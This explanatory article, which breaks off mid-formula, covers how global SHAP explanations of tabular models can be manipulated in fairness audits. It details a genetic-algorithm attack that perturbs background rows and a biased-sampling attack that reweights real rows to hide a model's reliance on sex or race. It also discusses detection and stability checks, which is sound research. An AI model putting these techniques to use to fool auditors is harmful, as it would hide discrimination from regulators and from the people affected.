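# Adversarial attacks on global SHAP explanations for tabular data

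## What a global SHAP explanation is computed from

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a machine-learning model's output by dividing it among the model's inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, and a Python library of the same name has made it popular. In tabular data, each row describes one case, such as a loan applicant, and each column, or feature, records one property of that case, such as income. The model takes a row's features as inputs and outputs a number, such as the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. A local SHAP explanation divides the number for a single row among the features, and a global SHAP explanation summarises these divisions across many rows into one figure per feature.

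Auditors look at that figure when a table contains a sensitive feature, such as sex or race, on which the model is not supposed to rely. A large figure for sex suggests that the model relies on it, and a figure near zero suggests that it does not. But the figure also depends on the data, because SHAP compares one set of rows with another, and somebody has to choose both sets. An adversarial attack on an explanation is a deliberate change to the model or to either set of rows, made so that the explanation comes out as the attacker wants while nothing else looks unusual. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers on the subject and locates the weaknesses mainly at two levels, the data and the model.

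### Features as players

Shapley values come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. In *Understanding Shapley value explanation algorithms for trees*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee illustrate the problem with a company that has three prospective employees, Ava, Ben and Cat, and knows what profit every possible team of them would make. The problem is how much of the profit to credit to each person.

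Shapley's method adds the employees one at a time and credits each with the change in profit when they join. The credit each employee gets depends on the order. If Ava and Ben can both do the same job, whoever joins first brings in the profit and the other adds nothing. The method therefore averages each employee's credit over every possible order.

In SHAP, the features are the players and the model's output is the profit. A trained model needs a value in every column, so SHAP simulates a feature's absence by replacing its value. It combines the explained row x, whose prediction is in question, with a background row z, which supplies the replacement values. For any set S of present features, the hybrid row r_S(z, x) takes the values of the features in S from x and all other values from z. The model can process this hybrid like any other row.

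The local SHAP value of feature i is then its average credit over all orderings of the d features:

$$\phi_i(f,x,z)=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[f\big(r_{\pi_i\cup\{i\}}(z,x)\big)-f\big(r_{\pi_i}(z,x)\big)\Big]$$

Here f is the model, π is one ordering, and π_i is the set of features that come before i in that ordering. The term in brackets is the change in the model's output when feature i switches from its background value to its explained value, after the features in π_i have already switched. Each ordering is a walk from z to x, one feature at a time. The steps of a walk must add up to the whole distance, whatever the order, and so the averages do too:

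$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(f,x,z)=f(x)-f(z)$$

A local SHAP value is therefore a share of a difference between two predictions. It does not measure a feature's importance in isolation.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley's averaging is the only additive way of sharing credit that has three properties: the shares add up to the prediction; a feature that is missing from the input gets nothing; and if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other inputs, its share does not fall. This uniqueness is part of SHAP's appeal to auditors, but it still leaves considerable room for choice. The theorem determines how to divide the output only once every set of present features has a value, and those values depend on the replacement data.

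An example from Chen and colleagues shows how much an explanation depends on the replacement values. Their model multiplies height in inches by 2, subtracts weight in pounds, and adds 10 if the person is female. The explained row is a man who is 70 inches tall and weighs 135 pounds. Against a background row of zeros, height receives 140, weight −135 and gender 0. Against a row of averages (70 inches, 135 pounds, gender 0.5), height and weight both receive 0 and gender receives −5, which makes gender the only feature with a nonzero attribution.

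No single background row is an obvious choice, so practitioners usually compute the local value against many rows and average the results. For a linear model with weight w_i on feature i, Lundberg and Lee reduce this average to w_i(x_i − E[x_i]), provided that the features are independent or SHAP treats them as independent. The background then affects the value only through the column averages. In a model with interactions, the value also depends on which feature values occur together in the same background row.

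The time needed for the exact calculation grows quickly with the number of features, since d features have 2^d possible sets. Fast exact algorithms exist for tree-based models, such as random forests and boosted trees. For other models, the library can approximate the values by sampling or regression. A SHAP value means the same thing whichever method is used, but approximation adds some error.

### From local to global values

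An audit concerns a model's behaviour over a population. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, define the global SHAP value by averaging over both kinds of row. Write F for the distribution of explained rows (the "foreground" in their terms) and B for the distribution of background rows. Then

$$\Phi_i(f,F,B)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim F,\;z\sim B}\big[\phi_i(f,x,z)\big]$$

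and, because every local explanation adds up to f(x) − f(z), the global values add up to the difference between two average predictions:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Phi_i(f,F,B)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim B}[f(z)]$$

A feature's global value averages signed SHAP values, so it can be negative. A negative value means only that the feature accounts for part of the amount by which the explained rows score below the background rows.

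A small example makes the arithmetic concrete. A model has two binary features, a sensitive feature s and an ordinary feature u. Writing f(s, u) for its output, let

f(0,0) = 0.2 and f(1,0) = f(0,1) = f(1,1) = 0.6.

Either feature is enough, on its own, to lift the output from 0.2 to 0.6, much as Ava and Ben could each do the same job. The explained row is (0,0). Half of the background rows are (1,0) and the other half are (1,1). With two features there are two orderings, which makes four walks:

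| Background row | Order of switching | Rows visited | Model outputs | Credit to s | Credit to u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | s, then u | (1,0), (0,0), (0,0) | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| (1,0) | u, then s | (1,0), (1,0), (0,0) | 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| (1,1) | s, then u | (1,1), (0,1), (0,0) | 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| (1,1) | u, then s | (1,1), (1,0), (0,0) | 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

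The explained row differs from (1,0) only in s, so s gets the full −0.4. It differs from (1,1) in both features, and whichever feature is switched last gets the full −0.4. Averaging over the two switching orders gives s and u −0.2 each.

The local values of s are −0.4 and −0.2, so its global value is their average, −0.3. The local values of u are 0 and −0.2, which average to −0.1. The two global values sum to −0.4, which equals the average output on the explained rows (0.2) minus the average on the background rows (0.6). A reader would conclude that the sensitive feature accounts for three quarters of the gap, a share that depends on both the model and the half-and-half mix of background rows.

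### The signed average and the bar chart

Many readers know global SHAP explanations from a bar chart whose bars are all positive. According to SHAP's *bar plot* documentation page, each bar shows a feature's mean absolute SHAP value over the explained rows. To compute it, the software averages over the background for each explained row, takes the absolute value of the result, and then averages these absolute values over the explained rows. Baniecki and Biecek use a sum instead of a mean, which ranks the features identically.

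The two summaries can disagree completely. Take the model above and a population in which half the rows are (0,0), a quarter are (1,0) and a quarter are (1,1). Suppose that an analyst explains every row in this population and also uses the whole population as background. The local values, averaged over the background, come out as follows:

| Explained row | Share of population | Value of s | Value of u |
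|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1/2 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| (1,0) | 1/4 | 0.20 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1/4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Signed average | | 0 | 0 |
| Average ignoring sign | | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The signed global values are zero whenever the explained rows and the background rows have the same distribution, because exchanging an explained row with a background row reverses the sign of every local value. They are informative only when the two sets differ, e.g. when one contains women and the other men. Mean absolute SHAP is informative with a single population, but it loses the direction of the effect and no longer sums to a difference in average predictions. An auditor therefore needs to know which of the two measures a report contains. Showing that someone can shift one does not by itself establish how far the other would move.

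### Two ways of making a feature absent

The substitution described so far, called interventional SHAP, ignores how features are related. If the explained row has s = 0 and the background row has u = 1, the calculation combines them, whether or not a row with both values could exist. For a set S of present features, it averages the model's output over replacement values from the whole background. Observational (or "conditional") SHAP instead uses the conditional expectation E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], so the absent features take values typical of rows with the same values for the features in S.

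Suppose, as an extreme case, that s and u are equal in every real row, with half the rows (0,0) and half (1,1), and that the model returns u. For the explained row (1,1), the prediction exceeds the average by 0.5. Interventional SHAP gives all of this to u, while observational SHAP gives each feature 0.25 because knowing either one reveals the other. If the developer replaces the model with one that returns s, the predictions on real rows and the observational credit stay the same, but the interventional credit moves entirely to s.

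Researchers have disagreed about which version is right. In the original paper, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional expectation and assumed feature independence as an approximation to make it easier to compute. Chen and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, later called the interventional version arguably more natural for explaining the model itself, because conditioning mixes the model's behaviour with correlations in the data. They added that observational values may be preferable for detecting whether a model uses a confounding variable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, describes two opposed positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost all purposes because conditioning confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object to them for risk management because they depend on the model's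 output for feature combinations that do not occur in the data, which can give highly correlated features implausibly large credit. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the application.

Interventional SHAP seems better suited to checking whether a model explicitly uses a sensitive feature, because a feature that has no effect on the model's output gets a value of exactly zero, however strongly it correlates with the others. The objection about unvisited points still applies, though, and the running example contains one. The row (0,1) appears in the third walk of the first table but in neither the explained rows nor the background rows. It is off-distribution, meaning that its combination of values never or hardly ever occurs in real data. If the model returned 0.2 there instead of 0.6, all its predictions on real rows would stay the same, but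 the global value of s would change from −0.3 to −0.4 and that of u from −0.1 to 0. Because SHAP values depend on the model's output on such rows, a developer can build a model to mislead SHAP.

### What the library does by default

Few users average over all the background data they have. Laberge and colleagues report that the SHAP library's exact and tree-based explainers pick 100 rows uniformly at random whenever the background data set is larger than that. SHAP's current documentation still gives 100 as the default maximum for its standard tabular component, which subsamples anything larger, and describes 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 background rows as normally reasonable choices. A user who passes in 50,000 rows may not realise that the explanation is computed from only 100 of them. In May 2024, project contributor CloseChoice proposed a warning message for this situation in *improve transparency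 concerning background samples*.

Honest subsampling does limited damage. With M explained rows and M background rows, all independent random draws, the standard error of a global SHAP value is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_F^2+\sigma_B^2}{M}}$$

where σ_F² is the variance due to the choice of explained row and σ_B² the variance due to the choice of background row. This follows from a theorem on two-sample averages that Laberge and colleagues cite in their appendix. (The confidence interval they print for the case of equal samples is half as wide as the theorem implies, apparently through a slip.) In the running example there is only one kind of explained row, and the local value of s is −0.4 or −0.2 with equal chance, a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 background rows the standard error is 0.01, so about 95% of random draws would put the global value of s between −0.32 and −0.28.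 But the formula assumes random draws. It gives no protection when somebody invents background rows or selects them to suit a purpose.

For tree-based models, what SHAP values mean also depends on whether the user provides background data. If the user does, the explainer defaults to the interventional approach, according to the SHAP documentation. Otherwise, it relies on counts, stored inside the model, of how many training rows went down each path of each tree. The background is then part of the model file, so an auditor has no separate set of rows to inspect.

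The other default is the output scale. For a two-class XGBoost model, the tree explainer by default explains the log-odds rather than the probability, so the SHAP values add up to differences in log-odds. An auditor who wants to reconcile them with a gap in predicted probabilities has to request the probability output, which the library supports only in interventional mode.

### The audit

The sum property of the global SHAP value gives it a direct connection to fairness measures. The demographic parity difference is the difference between two groups' average model outputs. For a binary sensitive feature s it is

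$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid s=0]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid s=1]$$

If the explained rows are the members of group 0 and the background rows are the members of group 1, the global SHAP values sum to the demographic parity difference, and each value is one feature's share of it. In the running example, all explained rows have s = 0, all background rows have s = 1, and the values −0.3 and −0.1 sum to a demographic parity difference of −0.4.

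The idea goes back to *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020). That paper and the SHAP library's guide, *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, calculate the division differently. Both explain the members of the two groups against one common background, then subtract one group's average SHAP value from the other's. If the common background is the entire data set, this gives the same answer as comparing the groups directly. Let group 0 make up a fraction p of the data. Comparing a group with itself contributes nothing, so the average for group 0 is (1 − p)Φ_i, the average for group 1 is −pΦ_i, and their difference is Φ_i. The guide uses a sample of 100 rows as the common background, so the agreement is only approximate.

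Laberge and colleagues build their audit scenario on this division. A company has a private data set and a private model that it wants to deploy. The auditor first requests the model's outputs for everyone in the data, separated by the sensitive feature. The company can agree to this without revealing any other column. The outputs show a demographic parity difference in favour of group 1. On census data, the researchers' models for predicting whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year gave an average output about 0.2 lower for women than for men.

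The company replies that a disparity does not prove that the model uses the sensitive feature. Other features may correlate with it, and some of them may be acceptable grounds for a decision. This reply has some merit, and the researchers support it with a simulated hiring process for a job that involves carrying heavy objects. The simulated employer considers only height and muscle mass and rejects anyone shorter than 160 cm. It hires 73.3% of the men and 11.0% of the women. A model that reproduces these decisions will show a large disparity whether or not it uses the sex column.

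To test the company's claim, the auditor uses global SHAP values, with group 0 as the explained rows and group 1 as the background rows. A large negative value for the sensitive feature would show that the model explicitly relies on it, and the company could not deploy the model. If the value is small, the company can attribute the disparity to other features and argue for deployment.

For this calculation, the auditor needs complete rows from both groups and the ability to run the model on arbitrary inputs, including hybrids. The company allows the queries but objects to sharing all its data on privacy grounds. Since the calculation would use a sample anyway, they agree that the company will send a subset of M rows from each group. In slides from April 2023, Laberge and colleagues present the audit as a conversation between the two parties, in which the company runs SHAP privately before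 sending anything. The bar for sex is large, and the company starts to consider which rows to send.

Even without any deceit, a global SHAP value near zero for a sensitive feature does not rule out disparity between groups. Laberge and colleagues illustrate this with two models that both classify a toy data set perfectly and show the same kind of disparity. The sensitive feature has a global SHAP value of −1 in one model and 0 in the other, which reaches its decisions through a correlated feature. Begley and colleagues produced such a pair from the census data by retraining a model with a penalty on the influence of sex. The two versions predicted the same outcome for more than 98% of test rows, and the demographic parity difference fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The SHAP value of sex correctly fell to zero, since the output no longer depended on that column. The values of marital status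 and relationship rose because the model now used them as proxies.

From this they conclude that one can suppress an individual feature's value, but cannot reduce the sum without making the model satisfy demographic parity. This is true as long as the rows represent the two groups fairly. It offers limited protection in the audit of Laberge and colleagues, because the auditor already knows the sum and the decision depends on a single term of it. The company only needs to make the disparity look as if it came from other features.

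The total can also mislead in the opposite direction. A credit-scoring simulation in SHAP's guide includes two reporting errors that push women's scores in opposite directions. The overall scores show no measurable disparity between men and women, but dividing the difference by feature with SHAP reveals two substantial contributions that cancel, one from job history and one from a purchase score that correlates with sex. Adding sex as a column moves the purchase score's whole contribution to sex, so the division depends on which columns the developer includes in the model. The division also cannot establish why a feature contributes. If women's reported incomes are lower, the SHAP values are the same whether their actual incomes are lower or someone recorded them wrongly.

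The following table lists the inputs to the calculation that someone could alter. Besides the data and the model, it covers the encoding of the features and the finished scores. "The company" means whoever develops the model and holds the data.

| Input | Its part in the explanation | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Background rows | Supply the values of absent features; their average prediction is what SHAP subtracts | The company, which selects the subset it hands over; the library may then subsample it |
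| Explained rows | Supply the values of present features; their average prediction is the starting figure | The company, if the auditor has no independent access to the data |
| Model | Returns an output for every real and hybrid row | The company; the auditor can query it but usually cannot inspect it |
| Feature encoding | Determines which columns count as separate players and how they represent a category or a quantity | The company's developers, normally before the audit begins |
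| Reported scores | Are the figures that the reader finally sees | Whoever runs SHAP: the auditor in the scenario of Laberge and colleagues, the company where it delivers a finished report |

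## Invented background rows: the genetic-algorithm attack

A company that supplies the background rows can change the numbers in them. This changes only the values that SHAP substitutes for absent features, so the model and its predictions on real cases stay the same. Baniecki and Biecek (2022), in *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, described a way to find such changes automatically with a genetic algorithm, a search that randomly varies a population of candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Laberge and colleagues credit this as the first technique to fool SHAP by perturbing the background.

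The two-page paper covers one healthcare task and one financial task, which the survey by Baniecki and Biecek lists as the Heart and Apartments data sets, with an XGBoost model and both global and local SHAP values as targets. Its summary gives no effect sizes. *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2021) describes the search more fully, for a companion attack on partial dependence. Laberge and colleagues measured how well the method works against SHAP when they ran it as a baseline for their own attack.

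### Why changes to other columns work

In the companion paper, Baniecki and colleagues change only the columns other than the one whose explanation they attack. In the audit, the auditor would notice a change to the sensitive column at once, because every background row must belong to the same group.

The running example shows why this can work. Against a background of half (1,0) and half (1,1) rows, the sensitive feature s had a global value of −0.3 and the ordinary feature u had −0.1. Suppose the company changes u from 0 to 1 in every (1,0) row. All background rows are now (1,1), and both features get −0.2. The sensitive feature's share of the disparity drops from three quarters to a half, although the company did not change the sensitive column. The model's outputs on the background rows also stay the same, because the model returns 0.6 for both (1,0) and (1,1).

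The trick depends on an interaction between the two features. In an additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each feature, the background affects the SHAP value of s only through column s, as in the linear case earlier, so an attacker who leaves that column alone cannot change the value. Boosted trees and neural networks usually contain interactions, which the attacker can exploit.

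### The search

Partial dependence, the explanation that the companion paper attacks, is a curve showing how a model's average output varies with one feature. To compute it for column c at the value v, an analyst sets column c to v in every row of the data and averages the model's outputs:

$$PD_c(X,v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(X_i^{\,c=v}\big)$$

Here X is a data set of N rows, and the superscript marks the substitution. When interventional SHAP treats c as the only present feature, the model's average output over the background is exactly the partial dependence of c at the explained row's value. SHAP also needs similar averages for all the other sets of present features. An attack that changes partial dependence by changing X therefore changes one of the averages used to compute a SHAP value.

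Baniecki and colleagues treat the explanation as a function g of the whole data set and search for an altered data set X that minimises a loss. They define two losses, where X₀ is the original data, T is the explanation the attacker wants, and the distance is the average squared difference between two curves:

$$L_{\text{attack}}(X)=\lVert g(X)-T\rVert,\qquad L_{\text{check}}(X)=-\lVert g(X)-g(X_0)\rVert$$

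Minimising the attack loss brings the explanation as close as possible to T, whereas minimising the check loss moves it as far as possible from the original in any direction. In the SHAP version that Laberge and colleagues describe, the loss is the size of the sensitive feature's global SHAP value, which amounts to an attack with a target of zero.

Each member of the population is a complete data set. In the companion paper the search goes as follows:

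1. The algorithm makes several copies of the original data and adds noise to each, with a larger variance than in later rounds.
2. In the crossover step, it picks pairs of parent data sets at random. Each pair produces a child that takes some whole columns from one parent and the rest from the other, and the child joins the population.
3. In the mutation step, it adds Gaussian noise to the data sets. The noise has mean zero and a standard deviation proportional to that of the column. The user can hold chosen columns constant and can confine values to the column's original range, in which case the algorithm redraws any value that falls outside.
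4. It computes the explanation for every data set in the population, and from that the loss.
5. It ranks the data sets by loss and draws the survivors, with better ranks more likely to survive. A few of the best survive automatically. The survivors go back to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm outputs the best data set. Laberge and colleagues describe the same crossover, mutation and selection steps, except that each pair of parents produces two children.

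Baniecki and colleagues considered swapping rows as well as columns between data sets, but thought this might shift the data too drastically. For neural networks, they also give a faster attack that follows the gradient of the loss. It requires a model whose output is differentiable with respect to its inputs, which rules out tree ensembles such as XGBoost. The genetic algorithm only needs the model's outputs, so it works on any model, and attacking a different explanation only requires replacing g.

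### How far the explanations moved

The companion paper's audit example uses the Heart data, which has five continuous and eight categorical columns. A model predicts heart attacks, and the auditor believes it should not use the patient's sex. The developer supplies altered data. With one version, the partial dependence on sex is about 0.5, which hides the model's reliance on sex, as a developer would want. With another, it is about 0.7, which makes the same model look unfair and would suit somebody trying to discredit it.

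Both versions alter three columns and leave the other ten, including sex, unchanged. Baniecki and colleagues measured the change in each column with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions, and reported averages of 0.026 and 0.023. They suggest that a change of this size might look insignificant. If the average includes the ten unchanged columns, the average change in the three altered columns is about four times the reported figure. The measure also compares one column at a time, so it cannot detect implausible combinations of values across columns.

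They also ran the algorithm with the check loss on several kinds of model, to see whose explanations were easiest to move. The results for tree ensembles on the Heart data, in millionths, are averages over six runs:

| Number of trees | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 1 | 3 | 29 | 70 | 152 | 321 |
| Random forest | 62 | 55 | 29 | 21 | 14 | 13 |

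Boosted models, the family that includes XGBoost, became much easier to manipulate as they grew, while random forests became harder to manipulate. The paper concludes that complexity generally makes explanations more vulnerable, although a model too simple for its task can be vulnerable too. For an auditor, the type of model seems to matter at least as much as its size.

The absolute amounts are modest. The distance is an average of squares, so 321 millionths corresponds to a typical movement of about 0.018 in the predicted probability. The largest distance for any model on the Heart data was 798 millionths, for a decision tree, which corresponds to about 0.028. Linear models barely moved, with a loss of zero on a synthetic regression task and 2 millionths on the Heart data, as expected with few or no interactions.

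These numbers suggest that the attack can change the SHAP explanation of a large XGBoost ensemble more than that of a small one, although they don't translate directly into SHAP values.

### The same search as a stability check

Baniecki and Biecek also present their algorithm as a way for users of an explanation to check how stable it is. An analyst with honest data runs the search with the check loss to see how far the SHAP values can move. This estimates something closer to the worst case than the standard error from the previous section, which describes how much a SHAP value varies between honest random samples.

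Experience with partial dependence suggests running the check several times. On neural networks, the gradient version tended to end at one of two opposite curves, so a single run would have found only one. The altered columns can also indicate which features the model combines. When Baniecki and colleagues attacked the explanation of age in the Heart data, the search succeeded by changing resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate. This suggests that the model combines these with age, since such changes would have had no effect in an additive model.

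An obvious weakness of the check is that the loss doesn't limit how much the data may change. A large change in the explanation could mean that the explanation is fragile, or just that the search moved far from the original data. An analyst should report both the change in the explanation and the change in the data, because a SHAP value that halves when the data hardly change is much more worrying than one that halves when the data are clearly different from the original.

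### Impossible rows

The missing limit is also what gives the attack away. Mutation adds noise to each column independently, whereas the columns of a real table constrain one another. Itzhakev (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, makes this point about attacks on predictions, with the example of body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. An attacker who alters height or weight has to alter BMI to match. The genetic algorithm has no step that does this, so it can turn a real row into an impossible one:

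| Column | Real row | Noise | Altered row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height (cm) | 180 | −8 | 172 |
| Weight (kg) | 81 | +7 | 88 |
| BMI | 25.0 | −3.0 | 22.0 |

Every value in the altered row is ordinary on its own. But someone who is 172 cm tall and weighs 88 kg has a BMI of 29.7, so the row's height, weight and BMI cannot belong to one person. Restricting each column to its original range would not prevent this error, since all three values are already within range. An auditor who recomputes BMI from height and weight will find the error without the company's original data.

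Most relationships in a table are looser than this, and noise weakens them gradually. Suppose each round adds noise of one tenth of a column's standard deviation. After 100 rounds, with no selection and no range limits, a value has typically moved by one standard deviation. A correlation of 0.8 between two columns has fallen to 0.4, because their variances have doubled while their covariance has stayed the same. Selection doesn't prevent this, because the loss depends only on the explanation.

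Laberge and colleagues attribute unrealistic rows to crossover as well as mutation, but in the companion paper's version, crossover alone is fairly harmless. All the data sets derive from one table and keep its row order, so each row in a child combines two noisy copies of the same person. Crossover therefore cannot attach one person's height to another's weight. It can still separate changes that happened to fit together, for example by taking height from one parent and weight from the other.

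Laberge and colleagues plotted the altered rows against the real ones after reducing both to two dimensions. On COMPAS, a data set of criminal offenders in Florida, the altered rows lay visibly outside the region that real rows occupy. On Adult, the census data from the earlier audit example, the two overlapped more, though the researchers caution that this may be an artefact of using only two dimensions. (Their text names a third data set, Marketing, on both sides of the comparison, evidently by mistake.)

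### What the auditor's tests caught

The auditor in this scenario tests statistically whether the model's outputs on the supplied rows could be a random sample of the outputs the company disclosed at the start, and does not examine the columns. Off-distribution rows tend to fail such a test because training does little to determine the model's outputs for them, so those outputs can take almost any value.

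The loss also doesn't constrain the background's average output. An attacker can reduce the sensitive feature's SHAP value by moving credit to other features, as in the running example, or by altering the background rows until their scores are close to those of the explained rows, which leaves a smaller difference to divide among the features. With the second method, the SHAP values no longer sum to the demographic parity difference, a figure the auditor already knows. Baniecki and colleagues had the same problem with partial dependence. Unless they centred the curve before measuring distance, the search mostly shifted the whole curve up or down by changing the average prediction.

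Laberge and colleagues first tried the genetic algorithm on their simulated hiring data. After about 90 rounds, the auditor's test detected the manipulation every time, and the search could only reduce the size of the value for sex to about 0.05 without being detected. They then ran it on four real data sets with 200 rows per group, for at most 400 rounds, stopping early after ten detections in a row. On Marketing (customers of a Portuguese bank) and Communities (crime rates in US communities), the test quickly detected the attack for both XGBoost models and random forests. On Adult, the test detected the attack less often, but the attack reduced the value for gender by only about 15% at most, even after two and a half hours.

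The researchers suspect that Marketing and Communities were difficult because they have many features, 20 and 98 respectively, which makes it harder to alter rows and stay close to real data. In the companion paper, however, Baniecki and colleagues added eight columns of random noise to the data before training neural networks, and the explanations became easier to change in 13 of 14 comparisons. Both findings can be true because extra columns give the search more ways to change an explanation and also more ways to produce an unrealistic row.

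The search takes so long on Adult partly because it has to recalculate the global SHAP values for every altered data set in every round. With 200 explained rows and 200 background rows, each value is an average over 40,000 pairs. Laberge and colleagues propose a different attack, which gives real rows unequal chances of selection and can compute the SHAP values once and reuse them. It found its weights in roughly 30 to 180 seconds and achieved larger reductions on all four data sets.

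This comparison comes from the developers of the competing method, and its conditions suited that method. Their attack keeps the distribution of the model's outputs close to the original, and the auditor's test examines those outputs. Baniecki and colleagues had assumed an auditor with no access to the original data, so they had no reason to preserve that distribution. They had also left Adult and COMPAS, which make up half of the real data sets in the comparison, out of their own experiments because these consist mainly of categorical columns, which they held constant during their attacks. The comparison also measures only the signed global value, so it doesn't show how much the genetic algorithm would change an ordinary importance bar chart.

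The results are good evidence that the search is easy to catch when its loss doesn't penalize detectable changes, but much weaker evidence that altered background rows are always easy to catch. Baniecki and colleagues had already suggested adding a penalty to the loss for large changes in the data or in the average prediction. An attacker could also add the result of the auditor's own test, since the algorithm only requires the loss to be a number. The version that Laberge and colleagues tested has neither kind of penalty.

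A search with a penalty on outputs might well pass the auditor's test. The running example passes it trivially, since changing (1,0) to (1,1) leaves every output at 0.6. But the penalty would not keep height, weight and BMI consistent, so an auditor who examined the rows could still find impossible combinations of values.

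## Real but selectively chosen background rows

A company can avoid impossible rows by supplying only real ones. The auditor expects a sample, so the company can choose which members of the group to include. Laberge and colleagues do this by giving each real row its own probability of selection, without changing the data or the model. An auditor who runs the standard SHAP library on the supplied rows will get the same figures as the company, and may take that agreement as evidence of honesty.

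### Samples that make decisions look fair

The idea comes from *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019). In the paper's scenario, a decision-maker such as a lender publishes some of its past cases and decisions so that outsiders can check its fairness. The outsiders compute the difference between two groups' approval rates, which is the demographic parity difference for yes-or-no decisions. The lender wants to publish a subset in which this difference is close to zero but which still looks like a random sample.

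The lender can easily make the difference in approval rates small by sorting the cases into four bins (men approved, men refused, women approved, women refused) and drawing as many from each as equal approval rates require. Fukuchi and colleagues call this case-control sampling. The weakness is that approved and refused applicants also differ in other ways. If approved women tend to be older and earn more, including extra approved women will raise the average age and income of the women in the subset, and anyone who knows the typical figures may notice.

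Stealthily biased sampling keeps the totals for the four bins but gives the cases within each bin unequal chances of selection. It sets these chances to minimise the Wasserstein distance between the subset and the full data. This distance is the least total movement of probability mass needed to turn one distribution into another, where a move between two people counts for more the more their features differ. Over-representing an approved woman therefore adds least to the distance when she closely resembles women the lender refused. The method tends to favour such borderline cases, so the distributions of age and income hardly change.

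Fukuchi and colleagues first tried this on simulated loans. Incomes range from 0 to 1, and the lender approves members of one group above 0.5 and members of the other above 0.3, so the approval rates differ by 0.2. Both sampling methods chose 200 of 1,000 cases and brought the difference below 0.1. A detector then compared the incomes in the subset with those of 200 independent cases. When the lender aimed for an approval rate of 60% in both groups, the detector rejected the stealthily chosen subsets in about 5% of runs, no more often than it would reject honest samples. On COMPAS, with the same target rate, the chosen records were as close to held-out data as random samples were. The results on Adult were similar. They also prove an upper bound on how much better than guessing a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two distributions of a single quantity, can detect the fraud. The bound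 decreases as the Wasserstein distance decreases.

Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) got less favourable results when they reran the method on Adult in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*. They measured fairness by the ratio of the two groups' rates of favourable outcomes, which was 0.30 in the original data. Regulators often require at least 0.8. Of 10,000 samples, only five passed all seven statistical tests against the full data. The highest ratio in an undetected sample was 0.47, with samples of 500 rows. With 1,000 rows, no undetected sample improved the ratio. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison puts the method at a disadvantage, because the method always targets full equality, while their own methods could target a lower ratio and reached 0.54. They tested it only on Adult because it took too long on larger data sets. Yamamoto and Hara have published a faster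 version that uses the sliced Wasserstein distance, a measure that takes less computation and is built from one-dimensional projections of the data.

Attacking SHAP is easier in one respect, because the company can leave the demographic parity difference visible and change only how SHAP divides it among the features.

### One coefficient per background row

The global SHAP value averages local values over every pair of an explained row and a background row. The order of averaging makes no difference, so the company can average over the explained rows first. For the sensitive feature s, this gives one number for each background row z_j:

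$$c_j=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_s(f,x_i,z_j)$$

This coefficient is the global SHAP value that s would have if z_j were the only background row. It depends on the model and the explained rows, but not on which other background rows the company supplies. If row z_j has weight ω_j in the background, with weights that are not negative and add up to one, the global value is

$$\Phi_s=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\omega_j\,c_j$$

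where N is the number of real rows in the background group. An honest company gives each row the weight 1/N. A dishonest one gives more weight to rows whose coefficients are close to zero and then draws its sample according to those weights. As the sample grows, its global SHAP value converges to the weighted sum.

The attack is fast because the sum is linear in the weights. The company computes the coefficients once and can then evaluate any choice of weights without running the model or SHAP again. The attack requires some programming, because the SHAP library averages over the background internally and doesn't return a separate value for each background row. Laberge and colleagues patched the library's exact explainer to store these values and wrote their own version of the tree explainer.

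The running example has two kinds of background row. Against (1,0), the explained row (0,0) gives s a coefficient of −0.4 and the ordinary feature u a coefficient of 0. Against (1,1), both coefficients are −0.2. Changing the mix changes the explanation as follows:

| Share of (1,0) rows | Share of (1,1) rows | Value of s | Value of u | Sum | Model output on every background row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
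| 50% | 50% | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.40 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 80% | −0.24 | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.6 |
| 0% | 100% | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.40 | 0.6 |

With 80% of the weight on (1,1) rows, the sensitive feature's share of the disparity falls from 75% to 60%. The attributions still sum to the demographic parity difference, and the model returns 0.6 for every row in both the sample and the full group, so an auditor who looks only at outputs cannot detect the selection. The proportion of rows with u = 1 has risen from 50% to 80%, but only someone who knows how u is distributed in the company's private data could notice.

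### Balancing a smaller value against a plausible sample

In real data, rows with small coefficients usually have different outputs from the rest, and the auditor already holds the outputs for the whole group. Laberge and colleagues therefore add a penalty for changing the distribution of outputs. Write B for the honest background, in which all rows have equal weight, and B_ω for the reweighted one. The company chooses the weights that minimise

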